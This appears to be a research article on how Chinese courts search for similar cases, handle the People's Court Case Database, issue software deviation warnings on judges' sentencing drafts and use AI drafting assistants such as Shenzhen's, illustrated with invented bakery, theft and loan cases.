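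The Guiding Opinions set the order in which a judge searches for similar cases. Guiding cases come first, then the SPC's typical cases (a looser category of cases it publishes as models) and its other effective judgments. Next come the provincial high court's reference cases and judgments, and finally the judgments of the next court up and the judge's own court. A judge who finds a similar case at one level may stop there. Except for guiding cases, decisions from the last three years have priority. The SPC had issued only 173 guiding cases by the end of 2021, so Yuan rarely found a similar one and in practice started with other SPC decisions.

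The preference for recent cases would be odd in a common-law system, where a precedent can be decades old. In Clarke and Yuan's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts–Comments and Response*, the law professor Donald Clarke argues that the search Yuan describes looks like a bureaucracy trying to reduce errors, which is a different purpose from respecting precedent. If so, a judge searches mainly to learn what higher courts would now consider a mistake. That would also explain why the SPC put more effort into how judges report the search than into how they should reason from its results.

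A judge may search for similar cases by keyword, by legal provision or through linked cases, using the public judgments website or other case databases. The SPC encourages courts to develop systems that suggest similar cases to judges more accurately, but the Guiding Opinions do not require a judge to use one, so a judge could carry out the whole duty without consulting AI. Yuan found that nobody really cared which database a case came from. Yuan tried the Shanghai courts' system only a few times, because it often suggested too few cases or poor matches and ran only on certain computers inside the court.

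The judge in charge is responsible for the authenticity and accuracy of the search results, whatever tool is used. The SPC had some reason to insist on this. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020) reports a legal blogger's accusation that at least 20 courts had cited a nonexistent SPC opinion since 2016.

The judge records the search in the trial report (an internal memorandum on the case) or in a separate search report, and puts it in the case file. According to Wang and Sun, this record must cover who searched, when, on what platform and by what method, along with the results, the main points of the similar cases and the issues in dispute. Courts also have to compile search results periodically, circulate them within the court system and file them with the court above.

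The reports Yuan saw were usually simple lists that copied the earlier courts' reasoning in full and didn't analyze how it applied. An assistant, or an intern like Yuan, often did the searching. The judge could meet the duty by showing colleagues the earlier cases, without saying much about them.

If the search turns up a similar guiding case, the court should refer to it (参照), unless it conflicts with newer law or a newer guiding case has replaced it. Judges may consider (参考) other cases but need not follow them. *"Should Refer to"*, a Chinese article on the meaning of this duty, argues that it applies only if the cases are similar, and that even then the judge may moderately adapt the outcome to fit their differences. Article 6 leaves the comparison to the judge in charge, who therefore has much control over whether the duty applies.

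If a prosecutor, a party or a lawyer cites a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to that case and why. If they cite any other kind of case, the court may respond by other means, such as an explanation at the hearing. Wang and Sun describe the duty to answer guiding cases as one for criminal trials, but Zhang (2020), writing for the Law Library of Congress, and Supreme People's Court Monitor apply it to parties generally, which fits the rule's coverage of parties and lawyers as well as prosecutors. Supreme People's Court Monitor suspected that judges would prefer to answer orally where they could, to reduce their risk under the judicial responsibility system.

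**Conflicting precedents.** If a search shows that earlier courts disagreed, the Guiding Opinions refer the conflict to a mechanism that the SPC set up in October 2019 to resolve differences in how courts apply the law. A judge with a pending case may need an answer sooner. Wang and Sun read the search order as also ranking the cases by force, which gives the judge some help.

### What the SPC added in 2021

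In November 2021 the SPC widened the set of cases requiring a search, as China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* reports. The new Implementing Measures list nine situations, which Yuan quotes. Three of them restate the 2020 list: a proposed referral to the judges' meeting or committee, unclear rules, and a leader's request. The other six are:

- major, difficult, complex or sensitive cases;
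- group disputes and cases of wide public concern that might affect social stability;
- possible conflicts with SPC judgments in similar cases;
- allegations that the judge has broken the law in conducting the trial;
- protests by the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office;
- cases in which a party or prosecutor submits a guiding case or an SPC judgment in support of a claim.

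The last item lets a litigant trigger a search by citing the right kind of case. The list no longer includes the open-ended "other circumstances" item from 2020.

The SPC seems to have written these measures for its own judges. Protests by the national procuratorate come to the SPC, and the measures allow a judge to search only guiding cases and SPC judgments. China Justice Observer also describes the change as applying to cases the SPC hears. Yuan cites the nine situations to support a broader claim, that "almost all cases" require a list of similar cases. This overstates the measures, since an undisputed case under a settled rule would fit none of the nine situations, but it may well be accurate about the courts Yuan worked in.

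The judge in charge submits the search explanation or report to the panel and to any judges' meeting or committee that discusses the case. A separate report goes into the auxiliary file, which the parties cannot see. The report must reflect the results objectively, comprehensively and accurately, so a judge may not leave out an inconvenient decision. Software can therefore have some influence, even though no rule requires the judge to respond to its output. If a tool finds an SPC judgment against the panel's position, the judge has to report it, just as if a person had found it.

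A panel must suggest sending a case to the division's professional judges' meeting if it proposes to depart from a guiding case or from SPC judgments in similar cases, or if its judgment would create a new standard. A court president or chief judge who notices such a departure can have the meeting called. If confidentiality or another reason rules out a meeting, the case goes up through the leaders for approval and may go straight to the adjudication committee.

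Discussion among judges is thus the normal route, and approval by leaders is the exception. This looks milder than the 2017 rule, but judges may have less freedom in practice than it suggests. Yuan reports that judges' meetings and committees are generally very cautious about supporting a proposal to distinguish a guiding case or an SPC case (to treat it as different enough not to apply). They also consider the draft's political and social implications, which a list of similar cases can help them see.

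### Must judges now search in every case?

The text that best supports a universal duty dates from May 2024, nearly two years after the press reports, so it cannot be their source. It governs the People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited cases that the SPC opened to courts and the public in February 2024. The database holds guiding cases and "reference cases", which the SPC has reviewed and approved. Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* reports 4,338 cases after ten months.

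The SPC's working procedures for the database took effect on 8 May 2024, and China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024) calls them a judicial policy document. Article 19 requires courts at all levels to search the database "when hearing a case" and to decide with reference to similar cases in it, according to the English text in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, an account by the law firm SLW. The article does not list specific situations that require a search, and SLW takes it to mean that judges must search.

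Finder reads the procedures more narrowly, as requiring a judge to include the database only when already carrying out a similar-case search. On her reading, the triggers in the 2020 rules still determine whether a search is necessary at all. The wording supports SLW's reading, because "when hearing a case" is hard to read as "when hearing a case that needs a search". Finder's reading fits better with the 2020 rules, which would have little effect if every case already required a search. On balance, the text now appears to require a database search in every case, while a wider search of SPC, high court and local judgments remains compulsory only in some.

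Even the broad reading does not require judges to consult AI. A judge can search the database like any other, and the cases in it have passed through several layers of human review. The database is also too small to give an answer in most disputes, since the SPC generally allows no more than two reference cases on the same specific point of law. Finder surveyed experienced judges, in what she calls an unscientific sample, and they said they would refer to the database because the SPC required it and they found it helpful. Several complained that it held too few cases, and one complained that the summaries left out too many facts.

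The procedures change the duty to give reasons more clearly than the duty to search. Under article 21, if a prosecutor, party or lawyer relies on any case from the database, the court must respond in the reasoning of its judgment. In 2020, courts had to respond in writing only when the case cited was a guiding case.

A judge who departs from a listed case that nobody cited is in a less certain position. Courts "shall refer" to similar listed cases, but may not use a reference case as the legal basis of a judgment. Neither article 19 nor article 21 sets out a procedure for departing from one. The 2018 rule applies if the departure would change the standard of the judge's own court or a higher one. It is less clear what happens if a court in Sichuan disagrees with a reference case from Guangdong. The Guangdong court is not above the Sichuan court, but the SPC has approved the case, and a cautious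 judge might treat that approval as the SPC's own view.

Finder reports that applying database cases counts in a judge's performance evaluation, which adds a career incentive. Its effect will depend on whether evaluators treat a well-reasoned departure from a listed case as a proper use of the database or as a failure to follow it. A judge who doesn't know how a departure will be treated will find it safer to follow the case.

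### A contract dispute under the current rules

Suppose a bakery orders ovens under a contract that sets a penalty of 300,000 yuan for late delivery. The ovens arrive six weeks late. The bakery sues for the full penalty but can prove losses of only 80,000 yuan. A three-judge panel in a primary court thinks 100,000 yuan is enough, but the province's high court has enforced the agreed penalty in several similar disputes.

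The judge in charge first searches the case database, as article 19 seems to require, and finds no similar case. If the law were clear and no one wanted a wider search, she could stop there and would not have to explain the search beyond her ordinary work on the case. But courts disagree on how far to reduce such penalties, so the 2020 Guiding Opinions require her to search further. She finds no guiding case or SPC decision, so she moves on to the high court's judgments.

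The judge must now describe her search in the trial report, which the other panel members read. She sets out the platform, the method, the results and the main points of the cases. She would have to do the same if she had found only cases that supported her.

How she must respond to the parties depends on which cases they cite. Suppose the bakery's lawyer produces a guiding case on penalties, a reference case that her own search missed, and one of the high court's judgments. The panel must state in its judgment whether it referred to the guiding case and why. The 2024 procedures require it to respond to the reference case there too, perhaps by pointing out that the late goods in that case were perishable. It can address the high court's judgment orally at the hearing. If the lawyer had not cited that judgment, the panel would not have had to explain to the bakery why it took a different view.

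Inside the court, the high court's judgments matter most. An award of 100,000 yuan might change a higher court's standard, so the 2018 opinions require the panel to take the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. The panel goes to the meeting and explains why proven losses should count for more than the agreed sum, but most of the judges there prefer the full 300,000 yuan.

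If the panel gives way, it need not explain why in the case system. If it holds to 100,000 yuan, it must record its disagreement and reasons there for the division head and the president, who can send the case to the adjudication committee. If the committee chooses 300,000 yuan, the panel must carry out that decision. The judgment must normally state the committee's decision and reasons, but the parties may not learn what the panel argued.

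A panel that favoured 300,000 yuan from the start would still have had to search for similar cases, report the results and answer the cases cited by the parties. It would not have had to go to the meeting or record reasons for disagreeing with it. Those extra steps fall only on a panel that departs from the high court's established position, and so protect that position. If the court's software had displayed 300,000 yuan as a predicted award and the panel had ignored it, none of these rules would have required a reason. An automatic alert on the draft might lead a manager to ask for one, depending on the court's system.

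If the panel skipped the meeting, the bakery would probably still have to challenge the award itself on appeal, because the 2018 opinions are only a policy document.

### Departures from guiding cases, and cases judges use without citing

All these procedures depend on judges admitting that they have departed from a case, and judges have ways to avoid that. *On Departures from Guiding Cases and Their Limits* (Lu Xingfu, 2022) describes how some judges ignore guiding cases, some follow them, some distinguish them by finding a relevant difference, and some depart from them. Lu uses "departure" only for a failure to refer to a guiding case that really is similar. He also cites research that found few courts referring to guiding cases and even some hostility towards them.

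Lu divides departures into two kinds. In what he calls internal departures, the judge avoids following the guiding case by appealing to the public interest or interpreting the case improperly. In external departures, the judge reasons that China is not a case-law country, so judges need not follow the guiding case. Judges who do this are rejecting the guiding-case system itself, and a better search tool is unlikely to change their minds.

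His remedies would put more weight on publicly stated reasons. Courts would need specific criteria for setting a guiding case aside in the public interest, and judges would have to interpret its main points together with its reasoning. A party who believed that a court had departed from a guiding case could take a "leapfrog" appeal straight to the SPC. This would give the losing side a remedy, whereas current rules leave correction mostly to judges' meetings and managers. But the SPC might also receive a great many appeals from parties who merely think their case is similar.

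Judges can also use an earlier case without mentioning it in the judgment, which Chinese scholars call implicit reference (隐性参照). Under the 2021 measures, a panel that follows a guiding case must cite it by number in its reasons. Other cases are easier to leave out, and Finder understands that judges may rely on reference cases from the database, apparently without citing them. The Third Circuit assistant's careful analysis of earlier decisions stayed in an internal report, and Yuan thought it a pity that none of it could appear in the final judgment.

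It is hard to tell how often judges leave out a similar case they consulted to avoid giving reasons. A judge may also leave out a case because its reasoning adds nothing, or because Chinese judgments traditionally rest on statutes. But judges do have an incentive to avoid citing cases, since a citation invites the losing party to argue that the cases differ. Supreme People's Court Monitor expected the same wish to reduce risk to influence how judges answer the cases that parties cite. If the judge leaves the case out, the losing party cannot challenge the comparison without knowing that the judge made it. This is true whether the judge found the case in a database or in a list that software displayed automatically.

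## How do deviation warnings work, and what follows when a draft triggers one?

Software can compare a draft judgment with earlier cases that the judge doesn't mention, so a deviation warning doesn't depend on the judge admitting a departure. The warning comes at the end of a process that starts with the electronic case file. At each step, developers or court staff make choices that affect which drafts look unusual.

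### From case file to alert

The software first has to turn documents into facts that it can compare. Jia Yu (2024), president of Shanghai's high court, reports in *On Digital Courts* that the court broke down 4.83 million judicial documents from six years, along with complaints, defences and other papers, into more than 1.34 billion data points. An average judgment yields over 400, such as the parties, the claims and the disputed issues. Older systems relied on judges to type in such information, and Jia concedes that some of those systems added to the work they were meant to reduce.

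Automatic extraction saves that labour, but a mistake in it affects every later step. If the program misses a confession, it will compare the defendant with people who never confessed. The Shanghai high court's tender for phase two of its digital court calls for software that lets judges edit the extracted facts and see the extraction rules. Judges can use these functions to correct the facts behind a comparison, but they then have to do some of the checking that the software was supposed to save them.

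The program then selects earlier cases, and someone has to decide how close a match must be. Li Rong and Hu Ze'en (2025), in *Supra-Normative Understanding and Practical Implications of Consistent Sentencing*, argue that this depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two cases may call for applying the same legal rule in the same way without being alike enough to deserve the same sentence, so sentencing comparisons need the strictest standard.

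A strict standard of similarity leaves too few cases to compare. In *Sentencing Prediction Based on Judges' Collective Experience*, Bai Jianjun (2016) examined more than 140,000 prosecutions for causing a serious traffic accident and found over 8,000 combinations of legally relevant facts, such as full responsibility, one death and a voluntary surrender. That averages fewer than 20 cases per combination, and the rare combinations must have had far fewer. Developers therefore have to ignore some facts or pool cases that differ. Luo reports that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar.

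The program calculates an expected sentence or a range from the selected cases. It might take an average or use a statistical model that estimates the effect of each fact. Bai's results show how much such a model depends on its data. By his measure, the certainty of sentencing in the traffic cases was 30.5%. It rose to 51.1% when he narrowed the range within which each factor could move a sentence, and to 73.4% when he also controlled the spread of the sample. Part of the last gain presumably comes from having fewer unusual cases to predict, and those are the cases in which a judge most needs discretion.

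The software next compares the draft with the expected sentence and checks the gap against a threshold. Jiangsu's ratio of deviation, for example, has a fixed limit. Setting the limit is as much a management decision as a technical one, because it determines how many drafts someone must review.

The timing of the comparison also matters, because an alert at the closing of a case reaches a judge who has already heard the parties and settled on an outcome. In Shanghai, the court attaches tested models to stages such as filing, the hearing and closing, and each model runs when a case reaches its stage.

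Fan Chuanming's *The Judge under Panoptic View* (2024) describes platforms that automatically send prompts and warnings to both judges and their supervisors. On the platform, a supervisor can see each judge's cases, the stage each has reached, the judge's decisions and how far they deviate from the preset standard. Judges have no equivalent view of their supervisors. Fan also describes "silent management", in which the system intervenes only after a judge breaches the norms or when there is a serious risk of a breach. Under that design, judges whose drafts match the norm might hardly notice the monitoring.

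### An invented theft case

The case below and all its numbers are invented. A man has stolen three electric bicycles and has two earlier convictions for theft. The judge drafts a sentence of 20 months. The software selects earlier thefts of goods of about the same value, for which the average sentence is 12 months. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the sentences spread around that average, is 3 months. The draft's distance from the average is:

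(20 − 12) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 standard deviations

The court has set the threshold at 2. Any sentence above 18 months or below 6 months triggers an alert, so this draft triggers one. But the result depends on which cases the software treats as similar.

| Earlier cases selected | Average | Standard deviation | Distance of the 20-month draft | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of similar value | 12 months | 3 months | 2.7 | Yes |
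| Thefts of similar value by repeat offenders | 17 months | 3 months | 1.0 | No |
| Thefts of any value | 12 months | 5 months | 1.6 | No |

In the second row, the alert rightly disappears because the software now compares the man with other repeat offenders. In the third row, it disappears only because the pool is so mixed that few sentences could stand out from it. The judge would see no alert in either case and could not tell from this whether the comparison was careful.

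Whether a draft triggers an alert also depends on how the court measures its distance from the average. Suppose the court used the percentage gap between the two, with a limit of 50%. The draft is 67% above the average in the first and third rows and 18% above it in the second. The mixed pool would now produce an alert, although the defendant and the draft are the same.

Some alerts will occur even if judges get every sentence right. If sentences followed a bell curve, a threshold of 2 standard deviations would flag about 5% of drafts. A threshold of 3 would flag about 0.3% and would let the 20-month draft through. A sentence can also be unfair without triggering an alert. If a first offender deserved 7 months but received 12, the sentence would match the average exactly.

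The permitted range could also shrink over time. If judges moved their drafts towards 12 months to avoid alerts, and the software added the new judgments to its pool, the standard deviation might fall from 3 months to 2. The same threshold would then flag a sentence of 17 months, which it would not have flagged before.

Zhou Shaohua's *A Rational Examination of "Same Judgment for Same Case"* (2020) argues that no two criminal cases are completely the same, and that a different sentence can be reasonable if it still fits the offence and does more justice in the individual case. The arithmetic behind a deviation warning doesn't test for this, so a supervisor would have to read the file to find out.

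### The systems in Shanghai and Jiangsu, and Xiao Baogong

Only some of the best-known systems compare a finished draft with earlier cases.

| System | Builder | What it compares | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 System, Shanghai | Shanghai high court and iFlytek | Evidence in the file with the required items; case facts with past sentences | May use the recommended sentence as a reference |
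| Digital court, Shanghai | Shanghai high court, with models that judges help to build | Case data with rules for spotting errors and risks | Check the alert and respond |
| Warning platform, Jiangsu | Jiangsu high court and Southeast University's law school | Actual sentence with predicted sentence | The Oxford institute describes no set response |
| Xiao Baogong | The Oxford institute names no developer | Case facts with judgments in similar cases | May ignore or reject the suggestion |

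The "206" system was originally meant to prevent wrongful convictions. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, more than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards behind the code. The software checks whether the file contains each required piece of evidence. It also learns from past cases to recommend a sentence, using the statutory range, the benchmark sentence (a starting figure), the sentence the court announced and the circumstances of the offence. The judge can receive this recommendation before there is a draft, so ignoring it is different from defending a draft that has triggered a warning.

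Official accounts have made large claims for 206. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer told the media that the software made it impossible for police to invent or omit evidence. A checklist can catch a missing witness statement, but it probably would not expose a false one that was complete and in the right format. Shuai Yinan, an outside scholar, found in *The Realistic Possibility and Necessary Limits of AI-Assisted Adjudication* (2020) that 206 and similar systems, including two in Chongqing, could guide and supervise fairly standard work but had trouble recognising and reasoning about complex, high-profile and novel cases. Those are probably the cases in which judges have the best reasons to depart from earlier decisions.

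Shanghai's alerts come mainly from other systems. Fan describes one used to supervise trials and enforcement. It has 23 warning points based on direct comparison, and it also analyses cases, hearings and complaints in more depth. Since 2023 the high court has added its digital court, a collection of small models each designed to detect one kind of problem. Judges propose the models and can build them on a platform that needs little programming. Jia presents this as a fix for older software that engineers designed without understanding trials. Many of the rules therefore come from people who know the work, though the court still tests each model and decides whether to use it more widely.

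Many of the errors these models check for are routine, such as a misstated interest rate or an unrefunded court fee, and few judges would object to those checks. Other models come closer to the substance of a case. The model for dangerous driving shows judges how typical cases were handled while they are still working on a new one, and Jia hopes this automatic comparison will inform and reasonably constrain their assessment.

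An alert can reach court leaders for reasons that have little to do with the judge. In one of Jia's examples, a court found in its data that certain representatives won suspended sentences for their clients far more often than normal, which might indicate corruption. The system now automatically warns court leaders when one of these representatives appears in a case, and the leaders must review that case closely within a set time. This could uncover bribery, but a defendant whose lawyer is simply good at the job would get the same scrutiny.

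Jiangsu's platform is the clearest example of a true deviation warning. Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted* (2018) credits the system to the university's law school and the provincial high court, and claims that many local courts in Jiangsu were already using it. The English notice describes a warning system for "different judges in the same case", evidently a mistranslation of 同案不同判, which refers to like cases that end in different judgments. The system had just won a place among ten innovative smart-court projects in a competition sponsored by the newspaper *Legal Daily*. The prize suggests that the legal establishment liked the idea, but it doesn't show that the system is accurate.

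Xiao Baogong takes its name from Bao Zheng, a medieval official famous for his fairness. Prosecutors and judges both use it to predict sentences. The Oxford institute has a separate entry for "Little Judge Bao", which a district prosecution office in Guangdong has used since 2022 and which other courts have since adopted. The two names are probably translations of the same name. Few details are available about where Xiao Baogong operates and for which offences.

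Prosecutors also use such tools. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes a Shanghai prosecutor whose AI system analyses the evidence in a theft case, recommends similar cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts the sentence. A judge may later receive a prosecutor's proposal that matches the figure from the court's own tool. If both tools were trained on the same past judgments, the match does not independently confirm that figure.

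### How often are the warnings right?

According to Fan, the SPC's technology plan for 2021–2025 set a target of at least 90% accuracy for all kinds of intelligent case-handling systems by 2025. Meeting that target would not necessarily make deviation warnings reliable. In a hypothetical court with 1,000 drafts, 20 of which contain a serious sentencing error, a program that correctly classified 90% of the sound drafts and 90% of the faulty ones would flag 18 faulty drafts and 98 sound ones. Fewer than one alert in six would be justified, so a supervisor who treated each alert as a likely mistake would usually be wrong.

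The counts Shanghai has published are mostly of models. By June 2024 its courts had proposed more than 6,000 uses, built 1,390 models, put over 590 into wider use and built more than 320 into the case-handling system. So few may have reached that system because the courts test their models strictly, or only because the work takes time. One model produced 923 leads on suspected sham lawsuits over car licence plates, but the suspects were litigants, and the figure doesn't show how often a warning about a judge's sentence is correct. The Oxford institute's entries on 206, Xiao Baogong and the Jiangsu platform contain neither error rates nor numbers of alerts.

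Researchers outside the courts have tried similar methods on published judgments. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* used a neural network and 460,486 judgments from the national website to predict sentences and identify deviating ones. Deviations were most common in three offences, including misappropriation of funds. Legal experts then examined two representative cases to see whether the method had identified them correctly, but two cases are too few to establish how many of its other findings are correct. Papagianneas also cites research that found large-scale removal of criminal and administrative cases from the judgments website, often because they were sensitive. Training a model on the remaining cases may therefore distort its baseline for a normal sentence, although courts can use their own internal records.

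Wu Yuhao's *The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion* (2021) bears more directly on whether a deviating sentence indicates a deviating judge. Wu analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Which judge heard the case explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentencing. Most judges' sentences stayed close to the collective norm. A few judges deviated markedly, and fewer still did so for several offences.

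Those results support some monitoring, since a defendant's sentence should not depend on who hears the case. But they suggest that an unusual sentence will more often reflect something other than the judge, such as facts the software didn't extract. Wu would leave judges near the norm alone and concentrate on those whose results differ from it over many cases, especially across several offences. That seems fairer than an alert on each draft, because odd cases tend to even out over a judge's record. It would be slower, though, and would probably miss a normally consistent judge who took a single bribe.

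Wang Yijue (2025) points out in *On the Substantive Approach to Standardised Sentencing in the Age of AI* that an accurately predicted sentence can still be unjust. If courts in a province had long been too harsh on petty thieves, a perfectly accurate model would flag the first judge to sentence one fairly. Wang also worries that technology meant to assist judges could come to control them.

### Must the judge justify the draft before going on?

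Luo's March 2026 article gives the strongest account of what happens after an alert. Luo reports that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed, which creates a presumption against independent reasoning. Some platforms automatically propose "corrections". Platforms may compare drafts with administrative guidelines as well as earlier rulings, so a judge could receive an alert for ruling as other judges have if managers have since chosen a different approach.

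If this is accurate, it comes close to the rule in the July 2022 press reports, at least for judges whose drafts set off an alert. But Luo's short summary of fieldwork and documents, from a July 2025 workshop at Cologne University, does not date the fieldwork, name the courts that demand a justification, or quote a rule requiring one. It is also unclear how many courts follow the practice, and whether judges described it or Luo inferred it from documents.

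Other sources support parts of the claim, most strongly the involvement of court leaders. Fan, drawing on earlier scholarship, describes monitoring systems that build a model judgment from similar cases and automatically issue a warning when a judge's document departs from it significantly. The systems are meant to help court presidents and division heads use their supervisory powers. Fan criticizes this, and Jia is proud of the system he runs, but both agree that the alerts serve managers.

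Judges in Shanghai also appear to have a duty to respond to alerts, even though the SPC's 2022 Opinions let users decline AI assistance. Jia writes that checking digital alerts and giving feedback on them has become part of judges' daily work, and he describes a closed loop in which supervisors follow up on an alert and assess the correction. This does not show that judges must justify their drafts in writing, because the Chinese word for feedback (反馈) could cover anything from a click on "no change needed" to a page of reasons.

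The claim that judges must answer "before proceeding" has the weakest support. It implies that the software, or a manager, holds up the judgment. In the wording Fan quotes, the Supreme People's Court's December 2018 opinions on judicial responsibility seem to distinguish between irregular operations, which systems should automatically block, and risks, about which they should give real-time prompts. A 20-month sentence where most judges give 12 is lawful if it falls within the statutory range, so it looks more like a risk than an irregular operation.

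Shanghai's design also suggests that an ordinary alert does not halt a case, because the platform that runs the models exchanges data with the case-handling system but does not interfere with its operation. Blocking is still technically possible. Jia describes a model that stops court staff from sending a petitioner an empty reply. A court could use the same function to block unusual sentences, and some of the courts in Luo's fieldwork may have done so.

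A court leader can also delay a judgment without any software lock. Fan's *The Operating System and Institutional Logic of Trial Management* recounts that since 2023 the SPC has promoted a system (阅核制) under which court leaders read and check judgments. Jia wants to send leaders the specific risks in each case for what he calls "smart review". When a leader must review a judgment anyway, an alert gives the leader a reason to ask about it, and the judge will probably have to answer before the judgment is issued. Fan warns that this kind of management may conflict with the judicial responsibility system and deprive the hearing of its importance. Such management may be what Luo observed.

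The Oxford institute says judges are free to disregard sentencing recommendations. This does not contradict Luo, because it concerns advice on what sentence to give, not alerts on drafts. Svetlicinii, like Luo, says a warning obliges the judge to explain the difference, but provides no better documentation.

### A national policy with local versions

The policy of warning about deviations is national and predates article 10 of the 2022 Opinions. The 2018 opinions called for intelligent systems to monitor and warn of deviations in the process and results of trials. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court issued further opinions which, according to Fan, call for systems to automatically identify the four types of case that leaders supervise and issue alerts about them. According to the Shanghai tender, the Communist Party's Central Committee called in February 2025 for courts to do more to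 build digital courts.

China has no single national warning system. Fan notes that local courts have moved at different speeds, and their systems differ in what they treat as a deviation. The intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang, uses 60 risk indicators in seven categories, with red, yellow and blue alerts. Its system is meant to promote clean government, whereas Jiangsu's platform compares sentences. iFlytek has supplied systems like 206 to Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other places, but these do not necessarily include Jiangsu's deviation ratio.

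Papagianneas calls this pattern "fragmented experimentation", in which the centre sets the principles, local courts try out their own versions, and different technical and legal standards emerge. Similar-case tools have spread much further than the better-documented warning systems. By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had systems that could automatically suggest similar cases to judges, and 3,191 had software to help with search reports. These figures, which Fan cites from an annual survey of court technology, do not show how many courts have deviation warnings.

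From December 2022 to June 2023, nine prosecution offices, including Beijing's, also piloted software that searched criminal judgments for possible errors and grounds to challenge them. The software could therefore have flagged an unusual sentence after the judgment, even if the court had no deviation warnings of its own, and the court did not control the office using it.

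## What do AI drafting assistants change in a judge's work?

A drafting assistant writes the first draft and the judge decides what to change, whereas a deviation warning concerns a text the judge has already written. The 2022 Opinions do not require judges to explain their changes, but keeping a paragraph takes less work than replacing it. How much this matters depends partly on whether the judge or the software supplies the outcome the draft defends.

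### Templates and language models

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States. It describes judges who read files hundreds of pages long that differ in only a few details, then write almost identical judgments. Software can take over some of this work by filling in a template or generating new text.

A template program fills in the blanks in a standard document with names, dates and sums from the case file. It uses fixed rules to choose among prewritten paragraphs, such as one for a defendant who failed to appear. The same inputs always produce the same document. Typical mistakes are a wrong sum or the wrong form, and a judge who knows the form knows where to look for them. But the program can't address a party's argument if nobody has written a paragraph for it.

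A large language model writes text piece by piece, estimating what is likely to come next based on its instructions and the documents it has received. It can therefore draft reasons about an argument that no developer foresaw, but it can also produce a confident paragraph about a contract clause or statute that doesn't exist. Since a mistake could be anywhere in the draft, the judge has to check all of it against the case file.

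Current systems combine the two methods. Shenzhen's system follows templates from the SPC and also generates the reasoning for a judgment, according to *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried on Newsgd. The template presumably supplies the headings, the parties' details and the closing formula, and the model generates the argument in between.

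### The Shenzhen system, followed through one case

Sources disagree about when the system began. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) gives 2023 as the start, but Newsgd's report points to a launch in June 2024, and William Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the court built the tool in 2024. The city's courts say they began exploring language models in 2023, so China Daily's date probably refers to early development.

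The reported figure of 85 processes is also a little unclear. Newsgd reports 85 workflows in addition to the four main stages from filing to drafting, while Zheng includes those stages in the 85 procedures, which span civil, administrative and criminal litigation. Either way, these are steps in handling a case, many of them probably clerical, rather than 85 kinds of legal decision made by the software.

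The example below uses an invented dispute to show the main steps, but the functions it describes come from Newsgd's report and *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025), a study of the Shenzhen court.

A lender sues for 200,000 yuan plus a year's interest at 12% (24,000 yuan). The borrower admits the debt but says the agreed rate was 6% (12,000 yuan). The written contract lists a rate of 6%, but a later text message from the lender mentions 12%.

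To help the judge read the file, the system analyses the facts, lists the key issues (here, the interest rate) and finds similar cases. A useful system would put the contract and the text message side by side. Fu Luqi, a senior judge in Shenzhen, told Xinhua that in a real case the system had found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led her to ask about them.

During the hearing, the system records what both sides say, analyses it as they speak, and flags further ambiguities according to preset standards. The judge asks whether the borrower ever accepted the new rate. Fu credited this kind of help with resolving a prolonged dispute in a single hearing.

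According to Liu and Li, the judge makes an initial decision and the language model then generates reasoning based on it. If the judge enters 6%, the model might write that the text message was only a proposal, and the draft would order the borrower to pay 212,000 yuan.

The judge revises the reasoning and makes the final judgment. Automatic proofreading may catch a misspelled name or a departure from the template, but it may miss an omitted fact, such as a voice message in which a borrower replied "fine" to a higher rate. If the judge remembers that message, she may have to reconsider the outcome as well as the reasoning.

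### Does the judge or the software choose the outcome?

Other systems are designed to run without being prompted by the judge. *A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court* (Wei, Kuang and Sun, 2022) describes a research system whose developers included staff of Zhejiang University, Alibaba and the Zhejiang high court. It extracts facts from legal texts and checks each piece of evidence for consistency with the rest. During the hearing, an automatic questioner combines fixed procedural questions with factual ones that a model generates from the debate. The system then summarises the disputed points, predicts the judgment and generates the judgment document.

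The prediction comes from a neural network that the developers built to include legal rules written in formal logic. In the loan case, the judge might receive a figure of 12,000 yuan in interest, along with a document supporting it, before settling on a figure herself. To decide on 24,000 yuan instead, she would have to reject both. A court could avoid this by switching off the prediction and using only the earlier functions.

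Shenzhen's arrangement is less clear-cut than Liu and Li's three steps suggest. Newsgd reports that the system can provide generated reasoning during trials, as well as judgments from similar cases. If the reasoning appears before the judge has decided, it can hardly be neutral about the result. A paragraph explaining why the text message did not change the contract amounts to a decision for 6%. Liu and Li's account deserves more weight on the order of events because they studied how judges and the model interact, while the Xinhua report mainly describes what the software can do.

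In 2026 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published *Guide to the Application of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field*. It covers AI agents, which are programs that plan their own steps and use other software to reach a goal. The guide bars courts from giving agents any decision-making power. The judge must expressly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and what the outcome is.

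The guide also calls for technical barriers: software must not offer "judgment suggestions" (裁判建议) or generate a conclusion with one click, and it should intercept requests for either. When an AI agent works in several steps, the judge must confirm each key decision before the agent continues. The guide gives the bare instruction "generate a judgment" as an example of excessive delegation, because a judge who types it skips the findings of fact and the legal reasoning.

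Under these rules, the judge in the loan case could ask for a draft after finding that the borrower never accepted 12%, but she could not upload the file and ask who should win. Still, the guide does not address reasoning that points to only one outcome, and a judge can click through a series of confirmations without thinking much about them.

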